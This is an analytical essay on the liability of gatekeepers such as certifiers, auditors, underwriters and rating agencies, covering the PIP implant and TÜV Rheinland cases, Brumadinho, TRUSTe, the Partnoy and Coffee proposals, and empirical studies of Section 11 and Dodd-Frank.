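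Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold nearly a million defective breast implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. To save money, it filled many of them with industrial silicone gel instead of the approved medical gel made by the American company NuSil. The fraud began in October 2002.

European law required PIP to get approval from a notified body before selling its implants. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state authorises to check products before they go on sale, and the EU AI Act also uses them. PIP could choose its own, and it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. Under their contract, TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and later its implant design, then visited periodically to see whether PIP was following the approved system.

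The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. On the facts before that court, TÜV Rheinland never consulted PIP's business records or ordered a test of an implant. In March 2010 the French health products regulator inspected PIP and found the unapproved gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, so its victims looked for someone else to sue.

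TÜV Rheinland was also a victim of the fraud. A French criminal court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, partly for deceiving the certifier. TÜV's lawyer, Christelle Coslin, complained that plaintiffs were suing a company that validated manufacturing procedures, when PIP had committed the deception. This is the usual objection to gatekeeper liability, but it leaves open whether a careful certifier would have noticed the fraud.

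### Schmitt and the duty to react to warning signs

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that the company would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

She lost twice in the German courts. The appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had a private contract with PIP, and that certification was meant to satisfy the conditions for selling implants, not to protect patients. It reasoned that giving patients rights under that contract would extend the certifier's liability without limit, a concern similar to Cardozo's. It also found that TÜV Rheinland was not at fault, because regular announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the Medical Devices Directive required.

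The EU court ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. The directive gives them the power to do more, and some discretion about when to use it. But if there are signs that a device may not meet the requirements, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to find out whether the manufacturer is complying and whether the certificate can stand. The court reasoned that the body's duty to suspend or withdraw bad certificates would otherwise be meaningless.

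The court also said, contrary to the German appeal court, that the purpose of certification was to protect the people who use the devices. But it did not conclude that patients could always sue. The directive contained no rule on compensation, and its requirement that notified bodies carry liability insurance did not create one. Whether patients could sue would depend on national law, which had to treat claims under EU law no worse than similar domestic claims and could not make them practically impossible.

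### Why Germany and France disagreed

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for TÜV Rheinland in June 2017. According to Langenbucher, the court found that the company had met its obligations because it could rely on the documents PIP supplied and did not have to make surprise visits or check the implants' contents itself. In a later case, the same court held that patients have no claim under the manufacturer's contract with the notified body but may have one in tort (the law of civil wrongs), depending on the facts.

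The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled against TÜV Rheinland in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). It applied the EU court's test and had evidence of a warning sign from the French criminal investigation. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had audited PIP's purchasing department between November 2004 and February 2009. PIP's purchases of NuSil gel had fallen sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, yet it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but did not falsify the NuSil figures.

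The judges upheld the finding that this was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed it. Simply asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would also have shown that PIP was using something else.

TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was harder than it sounded. PIP bought many raw materials and made several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to isolate the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the relevant implants needed, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. It argued that this work made sense only if an auditor already suspected something, and that PIP's rupture rate had stayed around the industry average until late 2009.

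That answer is fair for a modest shortfall in one year's purchases, but less convincing when purchases are zero and output equals that of the three previous years combined. An auditor who had opened the file could have asked where the gel was coming from without complicated arithmetic.

French and German law also differ in structure. A German claimant needs a rule intended to protect people like her, or a contract that extends to her. The French Civil Code starts from a broad principle that anyone whose fault causes harm must compensate for it. But the outcomes seem to have depended at least as much on the evidence. In Schmitt's case, the courts relied on a finding that TÜV Rheinland had never looked at PIP's business records. In the French case, TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department and missed what the department's records showed.

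If a certifier has to react to warning signs but has no general duty to search for them, it may be safer not to open the purchase ledger. Arlen warns about firms that avoid monitoring because of what they might find, and the same concern applies to certifiers. The French court reduced this incentive by treating checks on purchasing as a normal part of the audit. European legislators addressed it more directly. According to Langenbucher, they made unannounced visits compulsory after the scandal, so a notified body that never makes one now breaks a clear rule.

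### The French cases since 2013

The French courts took a decade to settle whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held it liable in November 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it. TÜV Rheinland had to pay about 1,700 women €3,400 each, some €5.8 million in all, while experts assessed their injuries. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in July 2015, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the women had to give the money back. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris.

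In February 2021, the appeal court in Aix ruled the other way, finding the company liable in a separate case with thousands of claimants (Cour d'appel, 2021). The Paris court also found the company liable that May, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, this excluded several hundred women.

The Cour de cassation confirmed TÜV Rheinland's fault in May 2023 but rejected the dates in both rulings. The Aix judges had held the company responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the judges had found that the auditors should have noticed the anomaly in November 2004. On that reasoning, a woman who received her implants in 2003 would struggle to blame a failure in 2004. The court sent the remaining issues to an appeal court in Lyon.

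On 29 January 2026 the Toulon court made its first final awards, to 371 women, most of them British. Earlier payments had been provisional. The awards ranged from €6,000 to €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*, which quotes the women's lawyer, Olivier Aumaître. He expected more rulings over the next two years.

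Nobody yet knows the full cost. In 2018 Aumaître multiplied €15,000 by an estimated 400,000 victims to get €6 billion, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. This advocate's figure assumes that every victim claims and wins. Even a small fraction of it would far exceed what a certifier earns from one client, so Cardozo's concern about open-ended liability applies to injuries too. The French courts accepted that risk without limiting who could sue.

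### The Brumadinho dam

Another German company, TÜV SÜD, faces claims over a dam that held back mining waste at Vale's iron-ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary certified the dam as stable in 2018. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people.

Brazilian prosecutors charged TÜV SÜD, Vale and 16 individuals. They allege that the engineers knew the dam fell short of the accepted safety margin and certified it anyway to keep Vale's business. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. If the allegation is true, the engineers hid a problem they knew about because Vale could have hired another certifier. At PIP, by contrast, the certifier failed to detect the problem.

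Victims' relatives and the town of Brumadinho sued TÜV SÜD in its home courts in Munich, where a court held its first hearing in September 2021. A TÜV SÜD subsidiary issued the disputed certificate in Brazil, so the claimants also have to show that the parent company is legally responsible for it. By early 2025, the Munich court had not given judgment and the Brazilian criminal case had not reached a verdict.

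Vale, unlike PIP, could pay. In 2021 it agreed to a settlement of 37.7 billion reais (then about $7 billion) with Brazilian authorities. Victims therefore had less need of a solvent gatekeeper to sue, so the case for holding TÜV SÜD liable depends more on deterring false certificates.

### TRUSTe and the checks that never happened

Private claimants have to prove that the certifier owed them a duty and that they suffered a loss, but a regulator may not have to prove either when it pursues a certifier for lying about its own work.

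TRUSTe sold privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors about how they handled personal data. It told the public it rechecked every certified site each year. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that it had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check, and accepted an order barring it from misrepresenting its certification process.

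The FTC relied on its general power to act against deceptive business practices. It did not have to show that TRUSTe meant to deceive anyone, that any of the websites had misused data, or that any visitor had lost money. Like BDO's alleged false claim about its AmTrust audit, TRUSTe's false statement was about its own checks, but the FTC did not face the hurdles that investors face in a securities fraud case. Website visitors cannot sue under the same law because only the FTC can enforce it.

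The FTC's second charge was that TRUSTe had given its clients the means to deceive the public. TRUSTe had become a for-profit company in 2008, but it went on recertifying sites whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen disagreed with this charge because the description had been true when TRUSTe supplied it and the clients were responsible for their own policies. She supported the charge about the annual checks.

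That charge was straightforward because TRUSTe had made a specific promise, and its records could show whether it had kept that promise. As with the filing deadlines for municipal bonds, nobody had to judge the quality of the work. But a certifier can avoid this kind of case by promising less, for example by never saying how often it rechecks its clients.

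## How much should a gatekeeper pay, and for what degree of fault?

TRUSTe settled for a small sum, while TÜV Rheinland may owe far more than PIP paid it in fees. We can't tell from either outcome how much a certifier must stand to lose before it checks properly.

A legislator has to choose both the degree of fault that triggers liability and how much the gatekeeper must then pay. A rule can be strict on one and lenient on the other. For example, Frank Partnoy and John Coffee both proposed making gatekeepers liable regardless of fault, but for only part of the loss.

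### What an auditor gains by checking more

Suppose that an auditor is strictly liable and chooses how much care, x, to take over each client. It picks the level that minimises its cost per client:

c(x) + q(1 − d(x))L

Here c(x) is the cost of checking, q is the share of clients hiding a defect, d(x) is the chance of detecting a defect, and L is the damages for each defect the auditor misses. More checking raises c(x) but also raises d(x), which reduces the expected damages. The auditor stops when the next test would cost more than it would save in expected damages.

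Suppose an auditor has 100 clients, five of which hide a defect. It catches 60 per cent of defects, so it finds three and misses two. If each miss costs the auditor $200 million, it expects to pay $400 million, or $4 million per client. If extra tests costing $1.5 million per client would raise the detection rate to 80 per cent, the auditor would miss one defect instead of two and pay $2 million less per client, so the tests are worth doing.

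A cap of K limits damages to the smaller of L and K. In this example, a cap of $50 million cuts expected damages at the original detection rate from $4 million to $1 million per client, which makes audits cheaper. But the extra tests now save the auditor only $500,000 per client, so it skips them, even though they would still spare investors an average loss of $2 million per client.

Under a negligence rule, if the court expected the extra tests, the auditor would do them and owe nothing for the defect it still missed. It would take as much care as under uncapped strict liability, and its fee would not have to cover damages, but investors would bear the remaining $200 million loss.

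This works only if the court knows which tests are worth their cost. Langenbucher cites Assaf Hamdani's argument that negligence is the best rule when regulators are perfectly informed. In practice, a judge must work out years later what a careful auditor would have done, as McLean did in BarChris. Auditors who cannot predict the judge's answer may do too much, or concentrate on work that will look good in court. Strict liability spares the judge this task, because the auditor decides which tests to do and pays for what it misses.

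The model leaves out reputation and assumes that the auditor can pay what it owes. An auditor with $30 million in assets has an effective liability cap of $30 million, even if it legally owes more.

### Partnoy's percentage

In his 2001 paper, Partnoy argued that the due diligence defence costs more than it is worth, because gatekeepers spend money building a record to show a court and then both sides spend more arguing about it. The SEC's Rule 176 lists circumstances that bear on whether a defendant's investigation was reasonable, but Partnoy knew of no court that had used it to dismiss a Section 11 claim.

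He would abolish the defence. Each gatekeeper would agree in advance to pay a percentage of whatever the issuer pays in damages for securities fraud, and publish that percentage. If an auditor agreed to 10 per cent and the issuer settled for $50 million, the auditor would owe $5 million, however careful it had been. The law would set a minimum, such as the gatekeeper's fee or between 1 and 5 per cent of the damages. Each gatekeeper would be liable only for matters within its role, so the issuer's lawyers would generally owe nothing for false audited accounts.

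Once the issuer had settled or lost, the amount the gatekeeper owed could simply be calculated. Nobody would have to examine how an auditor spent its 20½ hours, though the parties could still dispute whether a misstatement fell within its role. Partnoy compared this to reinsurance, in which one insurer pays another to take on an agreed share of its risk. He also hoped that smaller firms would win business from the dominant ones by accepting a larger share. That would help investors only if the smaller firms had enough money to pay it.

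Kraakman objected that strict liability would deter gatekeepers too much, perhaps so much that nobody would do the job. Partnoy replied that Kraakman had not considered letting gatekeepers limit their liability by contract.

The limit addresses that objection but weakens the incentive to check. The extra tests in the example cost $1.5 million, but an auditor that pays 10 per cent of a $200 million loss would save only $200,000 per client by doing them. Partnoy's scheme therefore has to rely on reputation and the issuer's own liability for much of its effect.

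Insurance could further weaken deterrence. Partnoy acknowledged that liability would no longer deter gatekeepers if they could insure against all of it. Underwriters already ask issuers to indemnify them, or reimburse them for damages, although the SEC disapproves of this for Section 11 claims. Underwriters still have reason to fear the worst frauds, because these can bankrupt the issuer and leave its indemnity worth little.

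Bankruptcy is a more serious problem for the percentage. Partnoy's example measures the issuer's liability by the cash it actually pays, but a bankrupt issuer may pay almost nothing, and 10 per cent of that would be too little to deter a gatekeeper. At WorldCom, the banks paid almost the whole settlement. To work in such a case, the percentage would have to apply to the damages the issuer owed, and a court might have to calculate them without a solvent issuer to contest the figure.

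### Coffee's multiple of fees

Coffee agreed that reputation had failed to keep gatekeepers careful and that strict liability should replace fault-based liability for all gatekeepers except lawyers. But his 2004 proposal capped liability at a multiple, such as ten, of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper had recently earned from the client. A regulator would set the minimum cap, though a gatekeeper could apparently offer a higher one.

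Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, answered Coffee's objections to leaving the amount to private bargaining. Coffee doubted that the four remaining large audit firms would compete to accept more liability than the law required. Partnoy thought they might, because investors would see the percentage of liability a firm accepted, whereas they cannot see how many people worked on an audit. Coffee also expected investors to ignore the figure during a stock-market bubble. Partnoy answered that a single number is easier to notice than a footnote, and that a rule can be useful even if it fails during bubbles.

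Coffee also worried that managers might choose a gatekeeper with little at stake, because it would be easier to talk into approving risky practices. Partnoy gave this as his main reason for a legal minimum.

Coffee preferred a multiple of fees mainly because he feared that a percentage could bankrupt an audit firm. If accounting irregularities cut a company's market value by $50 billion, 10 per cent of that would be $5 billion. Partnoy replied that damages are usually a fraction of the fall in market value. From 2000 to 2002, the average securities class action settled for between about $15 million and $24 million, excluding Cendant's $3.5 billion settlement.

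He also cited a study of 1,240 American companies in which the average annual audit fee was $1.3 million. Ten times that is $13 million, so he concluded that average liability need not differ much between the two proposals. But an auditor under his own scheme would pay only a share of each settlement. With a 10 per cent share and a $1.3 million fee, the two proposals would cost the auditor very different amounts:

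| Damages the issuer owes | Partnoy: 10 per cent share | Coffee: cap of ten times the fee |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| $24 million | $2.4 million | $13 million |
| $200 million | $20 million | $13 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $13 million |

The auditor pays more under Coffee's rule if damages are below $130 million, and more under Partnoy's if they are above it. The last row exaggerates the difference, because a company large enough to cause a billion-dollar loss would normally pay a higher audit fee. Even so, Partnoy estimated that Coffee's rule would have limited each gatekeeper's liability for Enron to a few hundred million dollars.

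Partnoy objected mainly that fees do not measure harm. He argued that an auditor would owe the same multiple of its fees whether the fraud cost investors $100 or $100 million, and would therefore take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. He seems wrong about small frauds, because Coffee described an insurance policy with a cap, and an insurer with a $13 million cap pays $100 on a $100 loss. But he is right about large frauds, because once losses pass the cap, the auditor has no legal reason to care how large they become.

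Liability set as a percentage of investors' damages has the opposite strength and weakness, since it always rises with the damages but never makes the auditor bear more than its share of them. Investors' damages also don't measure the harm to society exactly, because people who sold their shares before the fraud came out gained some of what the buyers lost.

Revenue is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether it includes consulting fees, which averaged $3.2 million in the same study, and gatekeepers would try to keep the figure small. This may be less of a drawback than Partnoy suggests, because if the definition included consulting fees, an auditor that sold a client more consulting would risk more by approving that client's accounts.

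Partnoy pointed out that a cap based on fees makes it harder to charge risky clients more. With a multiple of ten, each extra dollar of fee raises the maximum liability by ten dollars. If the auditor sees more than a one-in-ten chance of missing a fraud large enough to reach the cap, a higher fee makes the client less profitable. The auditor would have to investigate further or refuse the client.

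Partnoy counts this against Coffee, but gatekeepers arguably exist to refuse such clients. One of his own examples supports this view. Ernst & Young received warnings about false profits at its client HealthSouth nearly a year before the scheme was exposed, but could not confirm them. A higher audit fee would have done little for investors.

### Could liability drive honest clients away?

Auditors pass expected damages on to their clients through higher fees. Hamdani (2003) argued in *Gatekeeper Liability* that these fees may drive out only the law-abiding clients and leave the wrongdoers, who create the risk.

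Since the auditor cannot tell which clients are dishonest, it has to charge each of the 100 companies in the earlier example $4 million on top of the cost of the audit. The 95 honest companies therefore pay $380 million of the $400 million, though they caused none of the damages. If a clean report is worth only $3 million to an honest company, it will do without one, but a company planning to sell worthless shares will readily pay the $4 million.

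Each honest company that leaves raises the price of the audit for the rest. If 45 leave, the remaining 55 clients have to cover the same $400 million, at about $7.3 million each, and more of the honest ones may leave. If all 95 honest companies leave, the five dishonest clients have to cover $80 million each.

A $50 million cap slows this process. The charge starts at $1 million per client, so an honest company that values a clean report at $3 million stays. Even if every honest company left, the charge would rise to only $20 million for each of the five that remained. The cap therefore keeps honest companies in the market, though it also made the auditor skip useful tests.

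According to Langenbucher, Hamdani identified three possible results of strict liability in this situation. Honest companies may leave while the number of dishonest ones stays the same, the whole market may collapse, or nothing may happen. Here, nothing happens if every honest company values the audit at more than $4 million. If all the honest companies leave, the dishonest ones will stay only if they expect to gain more than $80 million each. They have a 40 per cent chance of getting past the auditor, so a successful fraud would have to bring in over $200 million, which is more than the damages it causes. If it would bring in less, they leave too and the market collapses.

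A market made up entirely of frauds is therefore unlikely, and investors would soon notice if only frauds were buying audits. Managers may accept a very high fee because the company pays it. The more realistic danger is that some honest companies leave the market and the rest pay more.

Hamdani also recognised that greater liability leads gatekeepers to monitor their clients and prevent misconduct. This can reduce the fee. If the auditor spends $1.5 million per client on the extra tests, and expected damages fall from $4 million to $2 million, each client pays $500,000 less than before. Whether liability drives honest companies away therefore depends partly on how much fraud the extra tests can catch, which might be very little when a client keeps a well-hidden second set of books.

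A mandatory audit changes the result because an honest company can avoid the fee only by leaving the stock market or staying out of it. If being listed is worth more than $4 million to each of the 95 honest companies, they all remain and the fee does not rise. The fee then works rather like a tax on being listed that compensates the victims of the dishonest few. It could still keep out some small companies, although auditors would probably charge them less because fraud at small companies tends to do less damage.

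Dishonest clients can still shop for a lenient auditor. Strict liability should make leniency expensive, but not for a firm with very little money. Such a firm can undercut its competitors by ignoring damages it could never pay, and it will attract the clients that careful firms refuse. A law that combines compulsory audits with strict liability must therefore also require auditors to hold enough capital or insurance to pay damages.

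### Sharing the bill between several gatekeepers

The model has only one gatekeeper, but a public offering usually has an underwriter, an auditor and at least two law firms. In *Multiple Gatekeepers* (2010), Tuch criticised earlier theorists for assuming either a single gatekeeper or several that could each stop a fraud alone. In practice, gatekeepers often depend on one another's work.

If an underwriter and an auditor each independently catch 60 per cent of defects, together they catch 84 per cent. If both rely on the same false sales ledger, the second check may add nothing. Both may also miss some facts, as happened with BarChris's false order figure, which was outside the audit and which the underwriters accepted on the treasurer's word. Tuch traced gaps in American securities law to this division of work between gatekeepers, and suggested reforms that would compel them to cooperate.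 In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), he added that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing.

Tuch compared gatekeepers on the same deal to joint tortfeasors, people whose separate wrongs cause a single loss. As with joint tortfeasors, dividing the damages among gatekeepers can weaken their incentives to take care. Suppose the auditor and the underwriter are both strictly liable and each pays half of the $200 million. The extra tests still cost the auditor $1.5 million per client but now save it only $1 million, because half the benefit goes to the underwriter. The auditor therefore skips them, and the underwriter may neglect its own checks for the same reason. Making each pay the full $200 million would fix this, but the two would then owe twice what investors lost and might spend too much on checking.

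A negligence rule can avoid this dilution. An underwriter that took reasonable care owes nothing, so a careless auditor cannot split the damages with it and has a strong reason to be careful. But the court has to know what each should have done given the other's work, or it may make both pay to run the same check.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 divides damages differently. A defendant in a Rule 10b-5 case owes the whole loss only if it knowingly broke the law. A defendant that was merely reckless owes a share that matches its percentage of responsibility, which is called proportionate liability. The act extended this protection to outside directors sued under Section 11, but not to auditors or underwriters.

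Suppose investors lose $100 million, and a jury finds the issuer 80 per cent responsible and its reckless auditor 20 per cent. The auditor owes $20 million. If the issuer cannot pay, the auditor may have to cover some of the shortfall, but generally no more than an extra 50 per cent of its own share, or $10 million here. Investors then bear the other $70 million. This limit does not apply to individuals with a net worth below $200,000 who lost more than a tenth of it, and the auditor can be liable for everything the issuer fails to pay them. The auditor could owe the full $100 million if it knew about the fraud, or under Section 11 if its due diligence defence failed.

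When each defendant is liable for the whole loss, investors can pursue an auditor that was slightly at fault simply because it has money, and the auditor may settle a weak claim to avoid the risk. Proportionate liability addresses this problem. But the act moves much of the risk of the issuer's bankruptcy from the auditor to investors, even though Kraakman's case for gatekeeper liability is strongest when the issuer cannot pay. It also gives an auditor less reason to worry about the underwriter's mistakes, because the auditor will not have to pay for most of them.

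### Germany's caps after Wirecard

German law caps what a careless auditor owes the company it audits. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2020, Langenbucher explains, Germany responded by raising the caps and, for gross negligence, removing them. In the model's terms, an auditor of a company like Wirecard now faces K if it is slightly careless and L if it is grossly careless. It therefore has a strong reason to avoid glaring failures but a much weaker one to improve an ordinary audit. Disputes about how careless the auditor was can also involve far more money than before.

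The reform gave investors no new right to sue. The auditor still owes its statutory duty to the company, and a company whose managers took part in a fraud may not want to sue an auditor that failed to stop them. If the company becomes insolvent, an administrator can bring the claim, but the money goes to the company's creditors before its shareholders. Investors who want damages directly from the auditor have to rely on tort law.

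Wirecard's investors found it no easier to sue BaFin, the German financial regulator, which had upheld a ban on short selling (betting that a share price will fall). The EU's Court of Justice accepted that German law shields BaFin from such claims, reasoning that the EU's short-selling rules aim to keep markets stable and efficient and do not give individual investors a right to sue.

Neither Germany nor the United States has made auditors strictly liable to investors, even after the Wirecard and Enron scandals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left auditors' liability largely as it was. German scholars cited by Langenbucher disagree about whether Germany's higher liability caps will make auditors more careful. Dörte Poelzig doubts that liability deters them much, while Uhlmann is more hopeful.

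## Does liability make gatekeepers more careful?

The German dispute over whether liability deters auditors is hard to settle because lawsuits can be rare either when liability works or when nobody enforces it. If underwriters fear Section 11 enough to check everything, investors will have little to sue over, but investors will also rarely sue if it is never worth the trouble. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs gatekeepers who face different degrees of liability and a measure of their care that doesn't depend on how often investors sue them.

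The traditional view is that Section 11 works. Tuch and Seligman (2022) credit it with encouraging careful due diligence by underwriters and helping to restore confidence in American markets after the Great Depression. Strauss (2025), in *IPO Gatekeeper Liability*, tested that view by counting how often gatekeepers pay. The paper was a preliminary draft in January 2025, and Strauss listed it that July as conditionally accepted by *The Business Lawyer*.

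### Underwriters and auditors rarely pay

Emily Strauss, a law professor, studied 3,805 initial public offerings (IPOs) from 1997 to 2019. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public. She also collected 261 IPO class actions filed between 2000 and 2019 under Section 11 and a related provision on prospectuses. Just under 7 per cent of the IPOs led to a suit.

| | Underwriters | Auditors |
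|---|---|---|
| Suits that named them | 205 | 16 |
| Suits that named them where the company went bankrupt within three years of its IPO | 17 | 3 |
| Settlements to which they made an identified payment | 7 | 9 |
| Average identified payment | $5.9 million | $8.2 million |

Averaged over all 3,805 IPOs, these payments come to about $11,000 per IPO for the underwriters and $19,500 for the auditor. If a gatekeeper expected to pay no other damages, these amounts would justify very little extra checking.

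Perhaps gatekeepers rarely pay because they do their work well. Only 85 of the companies went bankrupt within three years, and only 16 restated their accounts because of fraud. Strauss therefore looked for IPOs where the gatekeepers had probably done poor checks.

Investors sued the auditor under the Securities Act in only one of the 16 cases where a company restated its accounts. That company, HPL Technologies, had inflated its revenue by between 57 and 1,067 per cent, and the auditor paid $12 million of the $17 million settlement. In another 950 IPOs, the PCAOB sanctioned the auditor within five years, which suggests that the firm was doing bad work somewhere at about the time of the IPO. Only three of those IPOs led to a suit naming the auditor. Strauss also counted 243 IPOs of Chinese companies, whose regulators stop them from showing many documents to outsiders. Investors often sued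 the underwriters of these companies, but an underwriter made an identified payment in only one case.

The restatements are the best evidence that auditors escape liability for bad work, but there are only 16 of them. The PCAOB sanctions are weaker evidence because Big Four firms audited 795 of the 950 companies, and a firm that large can do one audit badly and another well. Strauss found that sanctions came almost five years after the first misconduct on average, when the three-year statute of repose would often have expired. The Chinese companies are also limited evidence, because a company that nobody could check properly may still have told the truth.

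Underwriters and auditors avoid paying in different ways. Almost every underwriting agreement requires the issuer to indemnify the underwriters. Courts in five federal circuits have refused to enforce these promises, but issuers generally honor them anyway. Investors' lawyers can therefore name the underwriters as defendants and then settle with the issuer and its insurer.

Rules on independence bar auditors from accepting the same promise. They protect themselves by refusing to settle weak claims for small sums. A due diligence defence depends on detailed facts, so the investors' lawyers have to fund months of evidence-gathering, and they get paid only if they win or settle. These lawyers seem to sue auditors only when they have a strong case. Only one of the 16 suits naming an auditor was dismissed or dropped, compared with a third of all the suits.

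Gatekeepers rarely paid even when the issuer was bankrupt, which fits poorly with Kraakman's theory. Payments by underwriters were identified for only three of the 85 bankrupt companies, and payments by auditors for only two. Strauss suggests that a long fight with the gatekeepers may not be worth the lawyers' time when there is no solvent issuer to provide an easy settlement.

Strauss sent a survey to 49 lawyers who work on public offerings, and ten replied. Seven of them ranked establishing a due diligence defence as the most important reason underwriters investigate. Many also pointed to the underwriter's reputation with large investors. In her later summary, Strauss calls gatekeeper liability "largely theoretical" and suggests that reputation and lawyers' professional norms sustain these investigations.

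That conclusion may underrate the law's effect. If lawyers insist on due diligence because they learned about BarChris at law school, then Section 11 affects how underwriters behave, even though they hardly ever pay under it. Repealing it might gradually end the habit. Ten lawyers are too few to establish this, but their answers don't support the idea that the law is irrelevant.

Strauss's study cannot show how carefully gatekeepers would work without Section 11, because all the companies in it were subject to that section. It also covers only IPOs, so it leaves out the WorldCom bond offerings. A bank may sensibly worry more about another WorldCom than about an average cost of $11,000. When Strauss asked the lawyers about the WorldCom ruling, three said it had led to more rigorous checks, and one said it gave underwriters an extra reason to be careful. Two saw no meaningful change, and four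 said the question did not apply to them.

Underwriters may also respond to liability by lowering the offer price instead of checking disclosures. Hanley and Hoberg (2009) discuss a 1988 theory that issuers and underwriters may price IPO shares too low as a hedge against lawsuits. Section 11 damages depend on the shares falling below the offer price, so if shares worth $20 sell for $16, their price has to fall by more than a fifth before the buyers have a loss to claim. The issuer raises less money, and its disclosures are no more accurate.

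Investors probably find it harder to sue now than they did during the period Strauss studied. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors suing under Section 11 must prove that their own shares are traceable to the defective registration statement (discussed in Coffee and Mitts, 2025). This is difficult if other shares were trading at the same time.

Making these suits easier might not be an improvement. In *Liability for non-disclosure in IPOs*, Choi and Spier (2026) find in a theoretical model that damages deter companies from hiding information, but the best award may still be zero, depending on how often courts make mistakes and how much litigation costs.

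### The rating agencies that refused

A change in the law can be more informative than a count of lawsuits. After the financial crisis, Congress tried to put credit rating agencies under Section 11 through the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. These agencies grade bonds by the risk that the borrower won't repay, and many of the mortgage-backed securities they had rated highly defaulted in 2007 and 2008.

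SEC Rule 436(g) had let issuers include credit ratings in a registration statement without the rating agencies' consent as experts, which shielded the agencies from liability under Section 11. Dodd-Frank abolished the rule on 22 July 2010, so an issuer that wanted to include a rating then needed the agency's consent, just as it needs its auditor's.

Standard & Poor's, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from public offering documents, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the ratings out, but this was a serious problem for issuers of asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of loans. If the sale depended on a rating, SEC rules required the prospectus to disclose it, and issuers could not do so without the agency's consent. The agencies' refusal to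 consent derailed a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by Ford car loans.

The same day, the SEC's staff promised not to recommend action for six months against issuers of asset-backed securities that left out the ratings. In a letter of 23 November, the SEC (2010) staff extended that promise "pending further notice", because the rating agencies still would not consent and registered offerings could not otherwise continue. According to Asset Securitization Report's *SEC extends no action letter on 436(G) repeal*, the industry's trade body said that the entire public market would have closed in late January without the extension. The exemption was still in place in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform (2022) published an appeal for the SEC to reverse it.

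Martha Coakley, the attorney general of Massachusetts, suggested that the SEC could instead have recognised new rating agencies willing to accept liability (Hamilton, 2011). In her letter to the SEC, she also pointed out that a decision not to enforce a rule does not make it lawful to break it. Recognising new agencies would have taken time, and it's not clear that investors would have trusted an agency they had never heard of.

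The agencies never accepted this liability, so we can't learn from the episode whether it would have improved their ratings. It does show that a few dominant gatekeepers can defeat a liability rule that depends on their consent. The agencies gave up fairly little by refusing, because they could still sell ratings for use outside the registration statement. An auditor is in a weaker position because the issuer must file audited accounts, and an auditor that always refused consent would lose that work to another firm.

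### More accurate ratings, or only lower ones?

Dodd-Frank also increased the agencies' liability in ways they could not refuse. Investors could more easily bring fraud claims under Rule 10b-5 by alleging that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate reasonably, and the SEC could more easily punish agencies for inaccurate ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) examined whether corporate bond ratings then improved.

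The study compared 18,606 rating announcements from January 2006 to July 2010 with 8,019 from then until May 2012, all for bonds of American companies outside the financial industry. If liability made agencies more careful, their later ratings should have predicted defaults better, and investors should have paid more attention to them.

But an agency can also reduce its legal risk by lowering its ratings, even if it has learned nothing new about the companies. It may be sued if it rates a bond highly and the company defaults, but it is unlikely to be sued for giving a low rating to a company that survives.

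After adjusting for differences in the companies' finances, Dimitrov and colleagues found the following changes:

- The odds that a bond had a speculative-grade rating, meaning a substantial risk of default, rose by 19 per cent.
- The odds of a false warning rose by 84 per cent. The study defined a false warning as a speculative-grade rating on a bond that did not default within a year. For an average bond, the probability of one rose by about 14 percentage points.
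- Bond prices fell by an average of 0.65 per cent after a downgrade, compared with 1.02 per cent before the act. Share prices also reacted less, falling by 1.2 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent, though the evidence for that change was weaker.

Investors' reactions to upgrades did not change significantly. Together, the results suggest that agencies became more cautious but not more accurate, and that investors learned to discount downgrades.

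The study could measure false warnings but could not test whether agencies missed fewer defaults after the act, which was the error Congress mainly wanted to prevent. No company in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating. The study also used a harsh definition of a false warning, counting any speculative-grade rating that was not followed by a default within a year. Most speculative-grade bonds do not default that soon, even when the rating is sensible. The results were similar when the researchers allowed two years for a default.

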